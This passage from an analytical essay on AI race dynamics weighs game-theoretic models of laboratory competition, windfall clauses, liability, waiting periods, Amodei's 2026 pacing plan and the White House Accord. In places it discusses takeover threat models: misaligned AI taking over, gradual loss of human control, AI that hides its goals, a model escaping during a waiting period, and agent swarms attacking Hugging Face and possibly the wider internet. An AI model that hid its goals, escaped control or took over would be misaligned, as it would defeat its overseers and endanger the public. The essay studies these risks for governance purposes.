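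Equality could also become more dangerous over time. If the agreement held AI software back while computing power kept growing, there would be about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

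A one-week head start would then be worth half of the explosion in 2033, and any of several equal developers could try to get one. Such a balance might therefore be safe while everyone kept to the agreement, but very dangerous if the agreement broke down.

### Does racing for a lead defeat its purpose?

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is about the view that a country should build AGI as fast as it can to get there first. This view rests on four claims: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who owns the AGI, and rivals are racing or soon will be.

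People who hold this view usually see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this leaves out most of the danger to the winner. They list five possible catastrophes, each bad enough to kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- a takeover by misaligned AI
- the use of obedient AI to dominate the world
- a preventive war
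- a series of disruptions that ends in collapse
- a gradual loss of human control as people rely more and more on AI

These depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%.

As in Abraham and colleagues' game, adding enough danger can make holding back the better choice for countries that trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They add that a country can influence its rival's choice, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

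*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main reason to race for superintelligence, the belief that it would bring a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. The paper describes three dangers that grow with the size of that advantage. A rival has a strong motive to attack before the leader gets superintelligence. A race also makes the leader more likely to lose control of the system. If the leader does win, whoever controls the system may be too powerful for democratic institutions to restrain.

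Supporters of an American lead reply that losing to an authoritarian state would be worse. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI. It says democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States, and has written that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

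Forethought thinks a decisive advantage for China would probably produce a single global dictator, and it worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in compute and algorithms. It still concludes that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese domination.

People who fear both an AI takeover and Chinese domination can still disagree about an American slowdown if they differ on how much it would reduce the risk of a takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown cuts the chance of a takeover by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of Chinese domination by 10. The slowdown is then worthwhile unless domination would be more than twice as bad as a takeover. If it cuts the chance of a takeover by only 2 points, with the same 10-point rise in the chance of domination, racing is better if domination would be more than a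 fifth as bad as a takeover.

Much of the dispute is therefore about facts. The sides disagree about how much a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk, which depends on whether researchers can detect an AI that hides its goals. They also disagree about whether China would race ahead during an American pause or slow down too, and whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If it couldn't, there would be less reason to fear either losing the race or having a single winner.

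A country could try to satisfy both sides of this debate by restricting its rival's access to chips and spending the longer lead on safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, restrictions that left the follower with no realistic chance of winning would give it no reason to gamble on safety. But if the restrictions left the follower some chance and made it more hostile, they could provoke the recklessness that the longer lead was supposed to prevent.

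## What would let close rivals slow down together?

A company that slows down alone makes the race somewhat safer, but it alone bears the disadvantage, while its rivals get much of the benefit. In Gan's takeoff model, three racing laboratories each put half their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan calculated how much that chance falls when one laboratory is held to a lower research share and the other two choose their best response. He then compared the result with a common rule that holds all three to the same share.

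| Research share of the laboratory that slows down | Rivals' research share in response | Chance of catastrophe if only one slows down | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone.

The two rivals slow down a little when one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06% of compute. That laboratory almost drops out of the contest, and each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to about a half. Each rival then has more to lose from a catastrophe, and finishing a month sooner raises its expected payoff by slightly less than before. This depends on the prize being large. By the same formula, the rivals would speed up if the prize were worth less than the business each laboratory keeps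 whether or not it wins.

The laboratory that slows down to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though everyone is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff more than doubles. If all three slowed down together, each laboratory's payoff would more than triple.

The laboratories still wouldn't stick to such a deal without enforcement. If one secretly went back to using half its compute for research while the other two kept to 0.06%, its expected payoff would rise by about another 40%, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 40%. Laboratories in this model set their pace only once, so they can't punish one that cheats. Firms that can watch and respond to each other may do better, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

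### Limits on speed or risk

A common speed limit removes the main reason to hurry, because no laboratory loses ground to another by accepting it. A limit on risk gives laboratories a reason to work on safety, because they have to make their systems safer before they can go faster.

The AI Futures Project's plan for pacing the US frontier includes a limit of this second kind. It relies on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. As Gan describes it, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. This strict regime cuts the risk from 75% to about 40% in the group's worked example. The group also argues that an AI that surpasses the top human experts could help align its successors if it were still under control, which is a reason to concentrate on the period before such an AI exists.

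A 40% chance of catastrophe is still appalling, and even keeping the total that low would require a fairly strict cap on each company's risk. If three companies carry equal and independent risks, each has to stay below about 16%. With five, the cap would be just under 10%.

The weak point is the assessment, because nobody can yet measure to within a few percentage points the chance that an AI will escape control. If assessors make honest mistakes in both directions, the company that moves fastest will tend to be one whose risk they underestimated. If companies choose their own assessors, they also have a reason to hire lenient ones.

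In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for particular dangerous abilities instead of estimating an overall risk. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. Everyone would restart only after putting adequate precautions in place. A company that found a danger would therefore not fall behind its rivals by admitting it. But it could avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly, and its rivals might prefer not to know about the danger.

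Alaga and Schuett also see antitrust law as an obstacle. Competitors that agree to develop better products more slowly may be breaking laws meant to protect customers from such agreements. Amodei accepted in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. American law does leave some room for coordination, since Justice Department guidance has officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan thinks it is worth distinguishing safety or pacing standards from agreements on prices, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that set the limit directly would avoid much of the problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

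### Changing what the winner gains

A merger removes a rival. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two cuts the risk from 75% to 53%, and a merger of all three would end the contest among them. Assisting a rival, as OpenAI once promised to do, can have a similar effect if the company that steps aside shares in the result. The main drawback of both approaches is that fewer people control AGI. A merger of the leading companies would also be about the hardest kind to get past an antitrust regulator, and it wouldn't restrain anyone outside the merged company.

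A windfall clause leaves the companies separate but makes winning the race less valuable. A company that signs one promises to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. In most versions the money goes to good causes, but companies could also share it with one another.

In the 2013 model, sharing the prize would give the leader in the opening case more time to test. When second place is worth nothing, a leader two months ahead can run only two of its six months of tests without being overtaken. If the winner has to give the loser a quarter of the prize, the leader can test for three months, and with a 40% share it can finish all six. The follower has less reason to rush because it gets something if its rival succeeds and nothing if it rushes and causes a disaster.

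In Gan's model, splitting half of the prize equally among the three laboratories would halve the part that depends on speed and cut the risk from 75% to 49%. Tan found a stricter condition for players about to deploy, who need a nearly equal split if the possible disaster is very large.

Companies also need a reason to sign. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the 2013 model and found that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. Collecting the money would be difficult, because a company with AGI might be richer than most governments and have the best lawyers in the world, including AI systems. A windfall clause also does little to restrain someone who wants power rather than money.

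Liability gives companies a reason to take more care if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. It is probably the easiest of these remedies to start with, since courts already apply it. In November Amodei argued that new AI laws shouldn't weaken liability, and that obeying those laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He also argued that liability isn't enough by itself. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about many things, agreed on both points.

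A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It will treat the danger as a hundredth of its true size. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, which is why Tan wanted developers to deposit money beforehand.

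### Publishing every discovery

Laboratories race less if they can't get ahead. Gan works out that if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable, they would all work from the same frontier and reach AGI together. A laboratory that did more research would improve its rivals' systems as much as its own, so it would gain no advantage in the race.

Publication also leads each laboratory to take into account all the danger its research creates. A laboratory working separately ignores the two thirds of the harm that falls on its rivals. With a shared frontier, a laboratory's research brings forward the arrival date and raises the danger in the same proportion, so it weighs the total hazard against the benefit of finishing earlier, as someone setting a common rule would. In the calibrated model, average research falls to the same 0.06% of compute without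 anyone setting a limit.

This is the most surprising of Gan's results and I suspect the furthest from anything that will happen.

Pooling discoveries would let close rivals slow down together only if they published everything immediately. A laboratory that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that keeps part of its research private has a reason to speed that part up. Gan also assumes that the shared frontier moves at the pace of the laboratories' average effort, so pooling discoveries doesn't make research faster, though in practice it probably would.

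The biggest weakness of having American companies publish everything is that foreign rivals would benefit too, which Gan leaves out of his model. Chinese developers would get the discoveries on the same day, and so would any careless developer with enough chips. Companies could publish only their safety research with much less risk, but that wouldn't stop anyone from getting ahead.

### Waiting before using a new model

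A waiting period keeps a company from immediately using its newest model to build the next one. It reduces the advantage of reaching a new level of capability first and slows the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although Anthropic has adopted only 14 days.

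If a new model makes research 50% faster, a company loses 45 days' worth of work at the old pace by waiting 90 days, and a week's worth by waiting 14. Forty-five days is nearly the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. If every company had to wait 90 days, none would fall behind the others.

A longer wait also limits how many times a year a model can help build a better successor. A 90-day wait allows about four such steps a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Since companies don't yet produce major new models every two weeks, the shorter wait would limit the number of steps only in a very fast takeoff.

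Companies could evade such a rule fairly easily. Amodei's proposal covers models that are significantly more capable than the last, so a company could make ten improvements of 3% each, which compound to 34%, and argue that none was significant. Anthropic's own version lets staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait. That exception makes sense, but research on making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful. The model could also still escape, since it is running throughout the wait.

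### The campaign for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google.

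They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car.

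Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August there was still no formal agreement to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order.

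The attack on Hugging Face was one reason he was worried. He thought that if AI kept improving at the same rate, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *AI*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, did not. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so a slowdown could cost it a lot, though that doesn't make Huang wrong. Parekh adds that "Washington called it a hoax".

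In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh's account of the five principles is the most detailed:

- A company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside banks.
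- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

These rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They go well beyond Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for published test results, regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. The power to block internal training matters most in a near-tie, since a company can otherwise gain months on its rivals from a system it never releases. Lotz reported that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

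### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

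On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes. Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race in his model, because a laboratory that speeds up would gain exactly as much as before.

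The audits could still lower the risk by making laboratories do more safety work. Gan calculated that if every laboratory raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would offset some of the added safety by going faster, raising their research from 50% of compute to 75%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, laboratories would also race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

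These results are probably too pessimistic about audits in one respect. The laboratories in Gan's model can't skip tests, so the model can't show whether an auditor would stop them from doing so. For two companies weeks apart, preventing skipped tests could be the most useful thing an auditor does. But under the Accord, an auditor who finds skipped tests can't stop the launch, and the companies don't have to publish the findings. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. A law could add penalties, but if it required only those steps, the companies would still decide how fast to move.

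### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when his own company was winning and preparing to go public. A leading company has reason to support a rule that preserves its lead.

Investors didn't seem worried by Anthropic's restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the day it announced its latest delay, and The Straits Times put the early gain at about 8%. Investors may have expected the rules to favour Anthropic or a careful reputation to attract customers, but one day's share price isn't enough to tell which.

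Some of Amodei's rules would help followers. If the government stops companies from going beyond a certain level of capability until safety catches up, a company below that level can keep advancing while the leader waits. Requiring a wait before the best models are used for research also sets the leader back more than a company that has no such model. The danger to newcomers comes more from fixed costs. A trillion-dollar company can easily afford a team of evaluators, but the expense could ruin a small one, which is a good reason to exempt companies far from the frontier.

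In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one laboratory, company or special interest group. Karpf agrees, but the two might disagree about how much AI companies should help write the rules.

Critics can also point out that Anthropic hasn't slowed down much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. This looks hypocritical, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere, because a company that wanted a common limit and expected to lose by stopping alone would behave the same way as one that didn't want a limit. A much better test would be whether Anthropic supports a binding law once Congress is about to pass one.

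### Would pacing help China?

If China is seven months behind and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies maintain theirs, the American lead would be gone in 14 months. If Chinese companies depend partly on American discoveries and slow down by a quarter as a result, the lead would last 28 months. On either assumption, American companies could slow down for a few months without losing their lead, but to keep it through a slowdown of several years, they would need either China's cooperation or some way to hold China back.

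Amodei wants talks with China and tighter controls on the chips it can buy. He rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei has endorsed.

Export controls give the US time to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China that the purpose is safety. China has called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A Chinese official has some reason to be suspicious when a company that says everyone should slow down also wants to cut off China's chips.

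### What outsiders could check today

Outside evaluators with an employee's access could already use records to check when a training run started, whether researchers used a new model during its waiting period, and whether a company finished the tests it had promised. Amodei also wants them to report incidents and to examine how a company trains its models, as well as the finished models. He says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and METR published findings about the company in November, so this kind of access is practical.

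Evaluators would have much more trouble enforcing a limit on the rate of progress than a rule about dates, such as a 90-day wait. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's recent rate of progress ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times its earlier rate. If the law had set the limit at twice the earlier rate, METR couldn't have said with any confidence whether Anthropic was breaking it.

Outsiders can only partly verify limits on compute. They can estimate how many chips a company has from its purchases and its data centres' electricity use. But companies use the same chips for research, safety work and serving customers, and power use alone won't show how much goes to each. An inspector would need the company's own records and a way to confirm that they were complete.

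Even small violations of a common limit on research compute could give a company a lead. In Gan's model, limiting research to 7.7% of compute delays the end of the takeoff by a year. A company that secretly used another five percentage points would finish about three and a half months early. The strict rule that brings the risk down to 6% would be even harder to enforce. A company that raised its research from 0.06% of compute to 0.12% would save six months, and no current monitoring could reliably catch a change that small. A moderate limit that inspectors can enforce may therefore be worth more than the model's ideal limit.

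Inspection is harder still between countries. An inspector who can check how a company trains its models can also learn how to copy them, so neither the United States nor China would readily admit inspectors chosen by the other. They could start with less revealing checks, such as counting the chips in declared data centres, but these would miss undeclared sites and wouldn't show what the chips were doing. The employees who signed the July statement acknowledged that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. Five months later, the tools for doing so across borders are the least ready.
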